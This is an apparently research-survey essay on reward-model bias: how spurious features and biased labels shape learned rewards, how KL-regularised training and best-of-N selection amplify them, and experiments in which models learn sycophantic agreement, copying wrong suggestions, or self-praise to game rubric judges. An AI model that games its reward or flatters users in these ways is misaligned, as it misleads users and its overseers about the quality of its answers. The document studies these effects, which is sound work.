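Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that a model can come to value a spurious feature even if annotators ignore it. They rule out label bias by assuming that changing only the spurious features of a response would not change annotators' preferences. They call the features that determine a response's true value "causal features".

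Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In the log-linear setting, a fixed list of features describes each response, and the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. Training changes only the weights. Let θ be the change in the weights from their starting values, and let D be the preferred response's features minus the rejected response's. The loss for a pair is −log σ(βθ·D), where σ is the logistic function and β is the KL coefficient. With β = 1 and starting weights of zero, this is ordinary reward modelling with a linear reward.

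Two sets of averages determine the result. The vector μ = E[D] records how much more of each feature winners have than losers, and the matrix Σ = E[DDᵀ] records how differences in one feature go with differences in another. At the minimum of the loss, the average of (1 − σ(βθ·D))D is zero. When βθ·D is small, σ(u) is close to 1/2 + u/4, and substituting this gives

Σθ = (2/β)μ

With one causal feature T and one spurious feature Z, the solution for the spurious weight is

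θ_Z = (2/β)(Σ_TT μ_Z − Σ_TZ μ_T)/(Σ_TT Σ_ZZ − Σ_TZ²)

The numerator contains the two channels that Moya and colleagues identify. The first, mean spurious bias, occurs when winners have the feature more often than losers, which makes μ_Z nonzero. The second, correlation leakage, occurs when differences in the feature correlate with differences in correctness, which makes Σ_TZ nonzero. Their Theorem 4.1 states that if either quantity is nonzero, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, even with unlimited data.

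The leakage term is subtracted because it is the part of the feature's excess among winners that is due to correctness. The feature's weight comes from what is left. If the feature usually accompanies correctness, winners should have it more often simply because they are more often correct. If they don't have it more often, the feature must be making responses less likely to win, and its weight is negative.

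### When the two channels cancel

Nothing is left if annotators follow a Bradley–Terry model in the causal features alone. Suppose they choose by aT, and let d_T and d_Z be the differences between the first and second response in a pair. The first response wins with probability σ(a d_T), so the average winner-minus-loser difference for that pair is (d_T, d_Z) times tanh(a d_T/2). Because T is binary, d_T is −1, 0 or 1, and tanh(a d_T/2) equals d_T tanh(a/2). Averaging over pairs gives

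μ_T = tanh(a/2) Σ_TT and μ_Z = tanh(a/2) Σ_TZ

The numerator of θ_Z is then proportional to Σ_TT Σ_TZ − Σ_TZ Σ_TT, which is zero. With many causal features and small differences in value, μ is approximately ½Σw, where w is the vector of the annotators' true weights. Solving for θ therefore gives a multiple of w, whose entries for the spurious features are zero. The full loss, without the approximation, also gives zero for these entries, because this is the aT + bZ case with b = 0.

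For example, suppose 40% of responses are right and have the feature, 40% are wrong and lack it, and 10% fall into each of the other two groups. If a = 1, winners have the feature 14 percentage points more often than losers, and Σ_TZ is 0.3. θ_Z is zero even though both channels are open.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. In their appendix, Moya and colleagues define "generically" as outside a set of problem instances with measure zero, and they note that a zero weight requires "exact cancellation" between the channels. If μ and Σ were picked independently at random, the chance of exact cancellation would be zero. But annotators' choices link μ to Σ, and Bradley–Terry choices based only on causal features link them so that the channels cancel exactly. The excluded set therefore includes the standard model of unbiased annotators. Moya and colleagues note that their theory requires only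 the averages μ and Σ, not Bradley–Terry annotators. But the result still depends on averages that don't cancel, and their assumption that annotators ignore the feature doesn't guarantee this.

The theorem has a further condition, which follows from the form of the linearised θ. This θ is 2/β times the coefficients from a least-squares regression that predicts the outcome of each comparison (+1 or −1) from the feature differences. The spurious feature therefore gets weight only if it improves this prediction after the regression has used the causal features as the model represents them.

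An imperfect measure of correctness is enough to make the reward track a spurious feature, even when the labels are unbiased. In the example above, suppose the labels are still unbiased but the model receives an estimate of T that is right 75% of the time, regardless of style. With β = 1, the linearised solution gives the estimate a weight of 0.32 and the spurious feature a weight of 0.46. The feature gets more weight because it matches correctness in 80% of responses, so it predicts the winning response better than the estimate does. As a result, a plain answer that is estimated to be right scores below a styled answer that is estimated to be wrong.

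Stopping early can also leave some weight on the feature. Training first moves the weights in the direction of μ, which favours any feature that winners have more often than losers. In the example where correctness is measured perfectly, following the linearised gradient raises the weight on Z to 0.22 by the time the weight on T is 0.56. The weight on Z then falls back towards zero as the weight on T approaches 0.92. Moya and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind, with Bradley–Terry labels based only on causal features. The spurious weights rose above the predicted size, then drifted down, but were still above it when training ended. They attribute the gap to reward differences too large for the linear approximation. The drift would also be consistent with an optimum near zero that training hadn't yet reached.

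Their other experiments each include some departure that could give a spurious feature weight:

| Experiment | What the labels depended on | Possible source of spurious weight |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, main test | Causal and spurious features | Label bias |
| Linear model, deployment test | Causal features only | A cap on the overall size of the weights |
| Neural network | A hidden quality score | Causal inputs that measure quality with noise |
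| Linear reward model, five items | Causal features only | A causal and a spurious feature that always differ together |

The cap matters because a model that can't put enough weight on the causal features can reduce its loss by using a correlated one. In the five-item test, overlap fails, so the data cannot separate the two features. The theorem doesn't cover that case, since it requires Σ to be invertible. The main linear test drops the assumption that annotators ignore the spurious features, so it shows the effect of label bias.

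### What more data can and cannot fix

Whatever gives the feature its weight, more pairs from the same source won't remove it. Moya and colleagues make this precise by splitting the error of a deployed model in two. Let J(θ) be the average log-probability that a model with weights θ gives to the correct preferences in deployment. Let θ* be the best weights for deployment, θ_train the weights that unlimited training data would produce, and θ̂ the weights learned from n pairs. Then

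J(θ*) − J(θ̂) = [J(θ*) − J(θ_train)] + [J(θ_train) − J(θ̂)]

The second bracket is the estimation term. Their Theorem 5.3 bounds it by a quantity that shrinks roughly as 1/√n, apart from a small remainder caused by regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The first bracket, the shift term, doesn't depend on n and reflects the difference between what is best on the training pairs and what is best in deployment.

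A spurious weight does its damage when the feature's relation to quality changes. If the averages for the causal features stay the same, J changes between training and deployment by approximately

(β/2) θ_Z (μ_Z in deployment − μ_Z in training)

Suppose the relation reverses in the example with the imperfect measure of correctness, so that losers have the feature 14 percentage points more often than winners. The average log-probability of the correct choice then falls by about 0.06, to first order. If the relation stays the same, this loss doesn't occur and the feature remains a useful clue.

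The neural-network experiment shows that the shift term can persist as training data grows. A hidden quality score determined the preferences, and the network received a scrambled mixture of causal and spurious inputs. The causal inputs measured quality with a noise level of 1.0, while one spurious input had a noise level of only 0.15. When the spurious correlations were reversed in the test data, accuracy was about 25%, compared with 50% for random guessing, and it stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

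Not every spurious correlation leaves a permanent error. If annotators follow a Bradley–Terry model in the causal features and the model can measure those features accurately, θ_train is also the best set of weights in deployment, so the shift term is zero and more data is the right remedy. If the shift term isn't zero, the developer needs a different kind of data. Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which adds randomly labelled pairs of equally good responses.

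### Random errors and systematic errors

Whether annotation errors average out depends on whether they favour some responses over others. Suppose annotators record the wrong choice in 20% of comparisons, regardless of the responses. A true preference rate of 73% then appears as 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27, or about 64%, and the estimated reward difference falls from 1 to 0.57. The developer needs more labels to detect this weaker preference, but the better-liked response in each pair still gets the majority of votes.

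An error that always favours the same kind of response moves the majority itself. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe a possible source. They suggest that annotators under sustained strain may come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. If a fraction f of the labels come from annotators in this state, and the state raises the chance of choosing the validating response by δ, the overall preference rate is

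p = p₀ + fδ

where p₀ is the rate without the effect. With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, an even split of 0.50 becomes 0.53. A reward model that fits this rate gives the validating response a lead of log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

Collecting more labels makes a developer more confident in the wrong preference rate. With 1,000 independent labels, the standard error of the rate is 1.6 percentage points, so the developer could barely distinguish 53% from 50%. With 10,000, the standard error falls to 0.5 points, and the same 3-point shift looks like a well-established preference.

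Shared working conditions make the shift harder to notice without making it smaller. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 annotators who each give one label and work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Their labels carry about as much information as 48 independent ones, but the average shift is still 0.03. Checking whether annotators agree doesn't help either, because people affected in the same way will agree.

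The mechanism is a hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data for it yet. The figures for f, δ and the correlation are illustrations. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate or label harmful content, and little of it concerns people who rank chatbot responses. A lead of 0.12 would also be modest. If correctness had a weight of 1, that lead couldn't raise a wrong answer above a right one and would mainly decide between responses of nearly equal quality.

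### Preferences that annotators would not endorse

Even exact knowledge of every preference rate wouldn't show what annotators value. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, separates the value that a person would assign to a response after full consideration, R, from the attention that the person actually gives to a comparison. The log-odds of choosing x₁ over x₂ are

h + k(R₁ − R₂)

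The attention multiplier k is zero if the annotator takes in nothing relevant to the difference in value, and grows with attention. The default h covers influences that don't depend on that difference, such as format or presentation order.

This gives another reading of aT + bZ. Suppose a right answer is worth 3 more than a wrong one on full consideration, but k is only 1/3 because errors are hard to spot. The weight on correctness is then a = 1, so a default preference of 1.5 for a familiar format can lead annotators to choose a wrong answer. If they examined both answers properly, they would reject the one they chose. Xing proves that a Bradley–Terry reward fits such data perfectly when attention is equal across pairs and the defaults reflect a consistent preference for some responses over others, so a good fit is not evidence that the reward is right.

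Xing's non-identifiability result generalises the point. Take the observed log-odds for any set of pairs, and choose any values R and any attention multipliers k. Setting

h = observed log-odds − k(R₁ − R₂)

for each pair reproduces the data exactly. Even the claim that wrong answers are better than right ones fits, given suitable defaults. If all defaults are zero, the labels still determine only which response in each pair is better, because any difference in value of the right sign fits with a suitable k. An even split could mean that two responses are equally good or that annotators missed a large difference. Neither a larger reward model nor more labels of the same kind can decide between these explanations.

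The result is this strong because h and k can take a different value for every pair. If the developer assumes that attention is constant and that only one known feature affects the default, the labels determine a and b in aT + bZ. But they would have to justify those assumptions with something other than the labels.

Uneven attention can also make the learned ranking wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, the true values of responses A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Annotators barely notice the differences between A and the others, but easily see that B is better than C. If the log-odds are 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C and 0.5 for B over C, the best Bradley–Terry fit, with equal numbers of each pair and C's reward set to zero, gives A about 0.27 and B about 0.33. The strong preference for B over C raises B's reward above A's, even though most annotators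 prefer A to either. No set of rewards can reproduce all three log-odds, because A's lead over C would have to equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C.

Xing looked for inconsistencies of this kind in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Inconsistencies around cycles made up 4.2% of the weighted variation in log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). Uneven attention could explain the excess, but so could pooling votes on different prompts and from different people. The practical effect was small, since the best single set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison.

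Low attention increases the number of labels needed even when the developer knows k and there are no defaults. To decide which of two responses is better with at most a 5% chance of error, any method needs at least 3.24/(k²δ²) labels, where δ is now the size of the true difference in value. For a difference of 1, the bound is 324 labels at k = 0.1. Halving k quadruples the bound, and at k = 0 no number of labels is enough.

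Xing suggests recording how long annotators take to decide. In an earlier perceptual experiment, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response time carried some information about the size of the difference, while a single choice carried almost none. Annotation may not show the same pattern, because someone who skims two long answers and misses an error can also decide quickly.

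## How optimisation turns a biased reward into reward hacking

A biased reward affects what users see only when a system searches for outputs that score well. Reinforcement learning does this during training by making high-scoring responses more frequent. After training, a developer can do it with best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one.

### The exponential tilt

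Developers usually limit how far training moves a model from its starting point. For each prompt, they look for the policy π that maximises

average reward under π − β KL(π‖π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(π‖π₀) is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over responses sampled from π. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence, so a larger β means weaker optimisation. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give this objective as the standard one in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse quantity, so the β in their formulas becomes 1/β here.

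The solution multiplies each response's starting probability by an exponential function of its reward:

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / C

where C is the average of exp(r(x)/β) under π₀, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why this is the best policy, take logarithms and rearrange to get r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log C. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

β log C − β KL(π‖π*)

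The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero if π = π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only maximum, though real training only approximates it. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, call π* an exponential tilt of the starting policy.

Now suppose the reward depends only on the spurious feature Z, and texts with the feature score higher by a constant gap. Each of them gains an extra factor of exp(gap/β), so

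new odds of the feature = old odds × exp(gap/β)

If 30% of the starting policy's responses have the feature, the odds are 0.43. With gap/β = 2, optimisation multiplies the odds by 7.4, to 3.17, so 76% of responses have the feature. With gap/β = 5, 98% do.

Whether a bias is large therefore depends on β. The hypothetical annotators under strain gave validating responses a lead of 0.12. This lead multiplies the odds of validation by 1.13 at β = 1, but by 11 at β = 0.05.

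### A covariance for any behaviour

A real reward varies for many reasons at once, and the behaviour of interest may not be what it rewards. Theorem 1 of Shapira and colleagues covers this case. Let g(x) measure any behaviour, such as g = 1 if the response agrees with a false belief in the prompt and g = 0 if it doesn't. Then

change in the average of g = Cov₀(g, exp(r/β)) / C

where Cov₀ is the covariance among the starting policy's responses. The proof takes one line. The new average of g is the old average of g·exp(r/β), divided by C, and subtracting the old average of g leaves the covariance divided by C.

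For a behaviour that is either present or absent, this becomes

change in share = s(1 − s)(m₁ − m₀) / C

Here s is the starting share of responses with the behaviour, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among those responses, and m₀ is the average among the rest. Shapira and colleagues point out that s(1 − s) is close to zero when the starting policy almost never agrees with the user, and conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge barely changes. This holds only while optimisation is moderate. For example, a behaviour with a starting share of 0.1% reaches 96% if gap/β = 10.

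When optimisation is weak, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change is approximately

Cov₀(g, r)/β = s(1 − s) × (difference in average reward)/β

With a starting share of 30% and a gap/β of 0.2, this predicts a rise of 4.2 percentage points, and the exact rise is 4.4. By Theorem 2, if this covariance is positive on average over a set of prompts, the behaviour becomes more common for every β above some threshold. Prompts where the starting share s is near 50% have the most weight in that average, because s(1 − s) is largest there. So the sign of the average reward gap determines whether weak optimisation increases or reduces sycophancy.

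Strong optimisation can reverse the direction, because the exponential gives most weight to the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues construct an example of this type. Suppose half the responses agree with the user and all of these score 1, while 90% of the corrections score 0 and 10% score 5. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.5. Under weaker optimisation (β = 10), its share rises slightly, to 50.9%. Under stronger optimisation (β = 1), it falls to 15%, because the few corrections that score 5 get most of the weight. Conversely, a reward model that prefers corrections on average can make a system more sycophantic if a few agreeing responses score extremely well.

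### Best-of-N selection

Let U(x) be the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than x. A response wins if the other N − 1 draws all score no higher, which has probability U(x)^(N−1), and any of the N draws can be the winner. Best-of-N therefore multiplies the probability of x by N·U(x)^(N−1), which gives Theorem 3:

change in the average of g = N Cov₀(g, U^(N−1))

This formula depends only on the order of the scores. If the feature alone affects the score, a gap of 0.01 therefore changes the output as much as a gap of 10, whereas in KL-regularised training the smaller gap would hardly matter.

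The proof assumes that no two responses tie, but a reward that depends only on the feature produces ties constantly. For N = 8 and a starting share of 30%, the formula then gives an impossible rise of 154 percentage points. Direct counting gives a share of about 94%, because the selected response lacks the feature only if all eight draws lack it, which has probability 0.7⁸, or about 0.06. KL-regularised training would need a gap/β of about 3.6 to reach the same share.

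### Features that spread under a correct reward

These theorems compare the start of optimisation with the end. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, follow the change one training update at a time. Let ω(x) be a response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. For any fixed property g of the responses,

change in the average of g = Cov(ω, g)

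This is a case of the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. Setting ω = exp(r/β)/C gives Theorem 1 again.

Under the equation, a feature can spread even when the reward is correct. It spreads whenever the responses that gain probability have it more often than the others do, so a correlation with reward among the sampled responses is enough. Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt mentioned an answer that another person had suggested, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. In separate runs, the suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time.

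After 100 updates, the researchers tested the models on questions where every suggestion was wrong. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost all of them. For models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no suggestions, switching from one wrong suggestion to another had almost no effect on the answers. The reward was correct throughout, but whenever a suggestion was right, copying it earned the same reward as doing the arithmetic.

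The summed covariances came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. Since the equation is an identity, this confirms that Soubki and colleagues could estimate its terms from samples. It doesn't confirm that the equation predicts training, and they describe the equation as a way to account for changes that have already happened.

### The smallest penalty that stops the rise

If the reward does favour agreement, a developer could subtract something from the score of agreeing responses. Shapira and colleagues work out how much. They consider all policies that agree with a false belief no more often than the starting policy does, and choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the tilted policy π*. Theorem 6 proves that exactly one such policy exists, and that ordinary training reaches it with the reward

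r(x) − κ g(x), where κ = max(0, β log(m₁/m₀))

The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing response by exp(−κ/β). κ is just large enough to give agreeing and correcting responses the same average weight, so the share of agreement does not change. Within each group, higher-scoring responses still become more likely relative to lower-scoring ones. In the example with the few excellent corrections, κ is 0.37 at β = 10. At β = 1 it is zero, because training already reduces agreement.

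Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that prevents agreement from rising on average, since a separate κ for every prompt would be impractical. The developer still has to know which prompts contain a false belief and needs a reliable detector of agreement. Training against an unreliable detector may lead the model to exploit the detector's mistakes, and penalising one feature can shift the bias to another. The theorem guarantees the smallest change as measured by KL divergence, but they didn't test whether this preserves more of a model's usefulness than a cruder penalty would.

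Penalising agreement with a false belief doesn't suppress correct answers, because every response that agrees with one is wrong. Features such as length or a confident tone often accompany correct answers, so penalising them can suppress those answers.

### When the feature brings correct answers with it

This example uses the same annotator as before, who follows the feature with probability λ and otherwise judges correctness without error. Again, 80% of texts with the feature are correct, compared with 40% of those without it. In the starting policy, 30% of responses have the feature, so 52% are correct overall. Here λ = 1, so the reward depends only on the feature.

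Optimising this reward still makes the answers better. The tilt doesn't change the relative frequency of texts with equal scores, so 80% of the responses with the feature remain correct. With gap/β = 2, the share with the feature rises to 76% and the share of correct answers to 70%. Best-of-8 raises them to 94% and 78%. Neither method can raise the share of correct answers above 80%, however strong the optimisation. With a perfect reward, best-of-8 would give a correct answer 99.7% of the time, since it would select a wrong answer only if all eight were wrong.

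For other values of λ, suppose that the reward equals the expected label and that best-of-8 settles ties at random:

| Reward used for best-of-8 | Responses with the feature | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 30% | 52% |
| λ = 0 | 46% | 99.7% |
| λ = 0.3 | 89% | 99.7% |
| λ = 0.6 | 94% | 94.5% |
| λ = 1 | 94% | 77.7% |

At λ = 0.3, every correct answer still outranks every wrong one. The bias makes the feature about three times as common as at the start without reducing correctness. Even at λ = 0, where the labels are unbiased, the feature becomes more common because correct answers have it more often. A developer who sees answers grow longer or more confident can't conclude from this alone that the reward is biased.

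Applying the agreement penalty to this feature would remove the benefit along with the bias. At λ = 1, κ equals the gap, so the corrected reward is the same for every response and correctness returns to 52%. The penalty is also too large when the reward depends on correctness. With the reward aT + bZ, a = 1 and β = 1, the formula gives κ = b + 0.34, which exceeds the feature's weight by 0.34. This excess cancels the rise in the feature that would come from correct answers becoming more common.

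All these gains depend on choosing among responses that the starting policy would already write. A model in training can also learn to add the feature to every response. If it gives the same answers as before but in a confident tone, every response gets the maximum score, but accuracy stays at 52%. Wang and colleagues expect such exploitation to be common because surface features are easier to produce than better reasoning.

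The KL penalty favours the harmless solution, but the margin can be small. A policy that writes only responses that already had the feature has a KL divergence of 1.20 from the starting policy, while one that adds the feature to every answer has a divergence of at least 1.40. With a gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the objective is 0.88 for the first policy and at most 0.86 for the second, compared with 0.30 for the starting policy. At β = 0.5, the second policy would score no higher than the starting policy.

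Collapse to the proxy therefore does not necessarily lower true quality. The gains disappear if optimisation breaks the link between the feature and correctness, for example when the model adds the feature to right and wrong answers alike. Quality falls below its starting level if adding the feature also makes answers worse. If a tenth of the correct answers that lacked the feature become wrong when the model adds it, correctness drops from 52% to 49% while the score is still at its maximum.

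### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* counts optimising a proxy as hacking when the true reward falls below its starting level. In the example, the feature's correlation with correctness is 0.37, so even the fully collapsed reward qualifies as a proxy. Best-of-8 isn't hacking under this definition, because correctness rises. Adding the feature without harming the answers isn't hacking either, because correctness stays at 52%, though it does meet the broader definition. If adding the feature makes some correct answers wrong, it is hacking under both definitions.

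Optimisation can break a sound correlation. In one of the paper's examples, a traffic simulator, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as cars drive roughly as people do. A system trained to maximise average speed used the cars it controlled to block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic already on the motorway moved faster, but the cars behind the blockage never arrived.

The paper also proves a lower bound on what happens to the true reward. For a correlation ρ,

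(gain in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) × [(gain in proxy)/σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)]

Gains are relative to the starting policy π₀, and each σ is a standard deviation among responses from π₀. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of π(x)/π₀(x) − 1 over responses from the new policy π, so it is large when π favours responses that were rare under π₀.

The bound gives different results for the two policies that earn the maximum score. For the policy that writes only responses that already had the feature, χ² is 2.33 and the bound guarantees that correctness rises by at least 14 percentage points. It actually rises by 28. For the policy that adds the feature everywhere, χ² is at least 3.97, and the bound allows correctness to fall by 44 points. But a developer who can't measure the true reward doesn't know ρ, so they can't calculate the guarantee.

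For the same reason, *Correlated Proxies* recommends penalising χ² instead of KL divergence, since χ² grows much faster when a policy favours responses that the starting policy would almost never write. In its language-model experiment, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one the proxy. The starting policy earned a true reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. The choice of penalty mattered far less than using one, as the best KL penalty raised the true reward to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty raised it to 16.94.

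A small average error does not ensure that optimising the learned reward improves the true reward, because the two can still be negatively correlated. In a toy model by Dandapanthula and colleagues, the starting policy usually writes good responses but occasionally writes one of several bad ones, which the learned reward wrongly scores higher. If 0.1% of responses are bad, with a true reward of −1 and a learned reward of +1, and good responses get 0 on both, the mean squared error is only 0.004 but the correlation is −1. After optimisation with 1/β = 10, bad responses make up 96% of the output. A thousand labelled samples from the starting policy would contain about one bad response.

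### Overoptimisation and the amount of data

In 2022, researchers measured how true reward changes as optimisation continues. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and used it to label pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on those labels and optimised language models against them. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true reward followed

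best-of-N: d(u − v d)
reinforcement learning: d(u − w log d)

where u, v and w are fitted constants that can differ between the two methods. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-N curve, which the researchers had chosen from data with N up to 1,000, also predicted the results for N up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels led to higher true reward. A KL penalty worked only like stopping early, since the true reward at a given divergence was the same with or without it, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

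The fall must come from errors that the smaller models made in learning from the labels, not from label bias, because the labels always favoured the response with the higher true reward. Gao and colleagues also show that in the simplest case, where the proxy equals a normally distributed true reward plus independent normal noise, selecting for a high proxy score yields a true reward lower than that score but never makes the true reward decline. The collapsed reward in the λ example behaves similarly, with correctness levelling off at 80%. A decline requires errors that get worse among the responses that optimisation favours.

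Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the number of labelled comparisons, M, to this picture. For a KL budget K, they prove that the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where the true rewards of responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and p is the share of responses that would be suitable for a given prompt. The logarithm comes from the mathematics of picking a maximum. The best of m independent normal draws lies about σ√(2 log m) above the average, and M comparisons can give information about at most 2M responses. They also construct a dataset and a policy that come within a constant factor of this limit.

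The KL budget should therefore grow only with log M. A smaller budget leaves information in the labels unused, and a larger one risks optimising the proxy's errors. Extra data brings slowly diminishing returns. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling set by the data by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M over that range. They trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a reward model with 70 billion parameters. For the smallest model with noiseless labels, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward under best-of-N, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the two logarithmic forms fitted this model's results almost equally well. For the two larger models, √log M fitted better. The pattern persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels.

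These labels also came from the true reward, so the scaling law describes scarce or noisy data, not biased data. To extend it to biased data, suppose that labels follow the annotators' reward, and that this reward and the target property are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Each standard deviation gained in the annotators' reward then brings an average gain of ρ standard deviations in the target property, or half a standard deviation if ρ = 0.5. More comparisons would raise the maximum annotators' reward that optimisation can reach, but would not change ρ.

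## Experiments with deliberately planted features

In real preference data, researchers cannot observe the target property directly or know in advance which feature labellers favour. They can avoid both problems by choosing the target themselves, planting a feature and checking which of the two a trained system follows. Some have planted the feature in the reward, others in the prompt or in the choice of training examples, and each design tests a different step between labels and behaviour.

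### A bonus for a known feature

The most direct design skips the labels and adds the bias to the reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied training in which a language model acts as a judge and scores each response against a written list of criteria. Their reward was

r(x) = q(x) + αZ(x)

Here q is the judge's ordinary quality score, between 0 and 1. A second judge sets Z = 1 if it detects the planted feature, and the bonus α was 0.5 in the main experiments. The reward has the same form as aT + bZ, with the graded score q in place of T. With α = 0.5, a response with the feature gets a higher reward than one without it unless the response without it has a quality score at least 0.5 higher.

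Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B, and the model in training was the much smaller Qwen3-4B. It trained either on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, or on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. Each run rewarded one of four features:

- lexical: particular words, such as "empower" on VerInstruct and a closing "feel free" on HealthBench
- tone: blessings and similar warm closing phrases
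- self-praise: a statement that the response is good or meets the user's needs
- format: a fixed structure, which on VerInstruct had three parts

The feature spread in six of the eight runs. It did not spread in the runs for tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, where the researchers suspect that the model produced the feature too rarely for the bonus to reinforce it. That explanation fits the covariance formula, in which a behaviour whose share starts near zero hardly grows at first.

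The researchers dated the start of hacking to the first training step at which two smoothed measures both passed their thresholds: the average gap between r and q, and the share of top-scoring responses that had the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. The odds ratio in the table covers the first 60 steps and is the odds of the feature among responses with q above 0.5, divided by its odds among the rest.

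| Task and feature | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio | Test score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |

The onset marks the spread of the feature, not a loss of quality. The gap r − q is 0.5 for a response with the feature and 0 for any other, so its average is half the share of responses with the feature. The thresholds of 0.08 to 0.12 are therefore reached when 16–24% of responses have the feature. The second measure also favours responses with the feature, because "top-scoring" meant a reward of at least 0.99, which they can reach with a quality score of only 0.49.

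The test scores are better evidence of harm. The VerInstruct models were tested on IFBench, a separate test of instruction-following. Qwen3-4B scored 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without a bonus, while all three models that learned the planted feature scored below 28. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. The lexical and tone bonuses removed most of this gain but left the model slightly above its starting score, so neither run would count as hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. The self-praise run would count, because its score fell to 36.1.

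The reward didn't require any loss of quality. Its maximum of 1.5 goes to a perfect response that also has the feature, and a model could add "feel free to ask" to an otherwise unchanged answer. The damage must come from features that interfere with the task, or from training that raises the bonus while making everything else worse. Self-praise had the lowest odds ratio and the worst final score on both tasks, which suggests that it interfered.

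### What makes a feature spread

Wang, Hao and colleagues argue that the odds ratio predicts how soon a model discovers the bonus. If good responses have the feature more often than bad ones, rewarding quality also makes the feature more common, as when the arithmetic model learned to copy suggestions that were often right. Within each task, models do discover the bonus sooner when the odds ratio is higher.

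The researchers' runs with other bonus sizes weaken this explanation. With α = 0.3, the format feature on VerInstruct had an odds ratio of 0.88 and set in at step 316, while the lexical feature on HealthBench had a lower ratio, 0.79, but set in at step 133. With α = 1, the ratios were 0.95 and 0.87 and the onsets were steps 262 and 70, so the feature with the lower ratio again set in earlier. These figures contradict the researchers' statement that the relation held at every bonus size. Runs on different tasks may not be comparable, but that would leave only three features per task to compare. The starting frequency of each feature might also explain the order, since the covariance depends on it.

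A larger bonus made both features start spreading earlier but had little effect on how fast they spread afterwards. As the bonus size α rose from 0.3 to 0.5 and then 1, onset moved from step 133 to 91 and then 70 for the lexical feature, and from step 316 to 301 and then 262 for the format feature. The format feature took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% prevalence at every bonus size, while the lexical feature went from 20% to 60% in fewer than 30 steps.

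The likely reason is that the format was hard to write. When asked to produce each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the lexical feature every time, tone 99% of the time and self-praise 95% of the time, but format only 66% of the time. The exponential tilt theory doesn't account for this difficulty because it assumes that training can reach any policy.

These experiments test only the effect of optimising for a biased reward. Nobody trained a reward model, so the experiments can't show that biased labels would produce such a reward. The quality score also came from a language model, which may have its own preferences. Two of the researchers checked the score by marking responses from 24 evaluation steps, and their marks differed from the model's by 0.095 on average.

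### A mistaken belief planted in the prompt

Shapira and colleagues started instead with reward models that other groups had trained on human comparisons. Their "bias injection" changes the prompt but not the labels. In one version, the user asks a question and adds a tentative guess, for example that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In the other, the user challenges the chatbot's earlier answer and asks whether it is sure. The questions came mainly from two collections of factual questions, TruthfulQA and TriviaQA.

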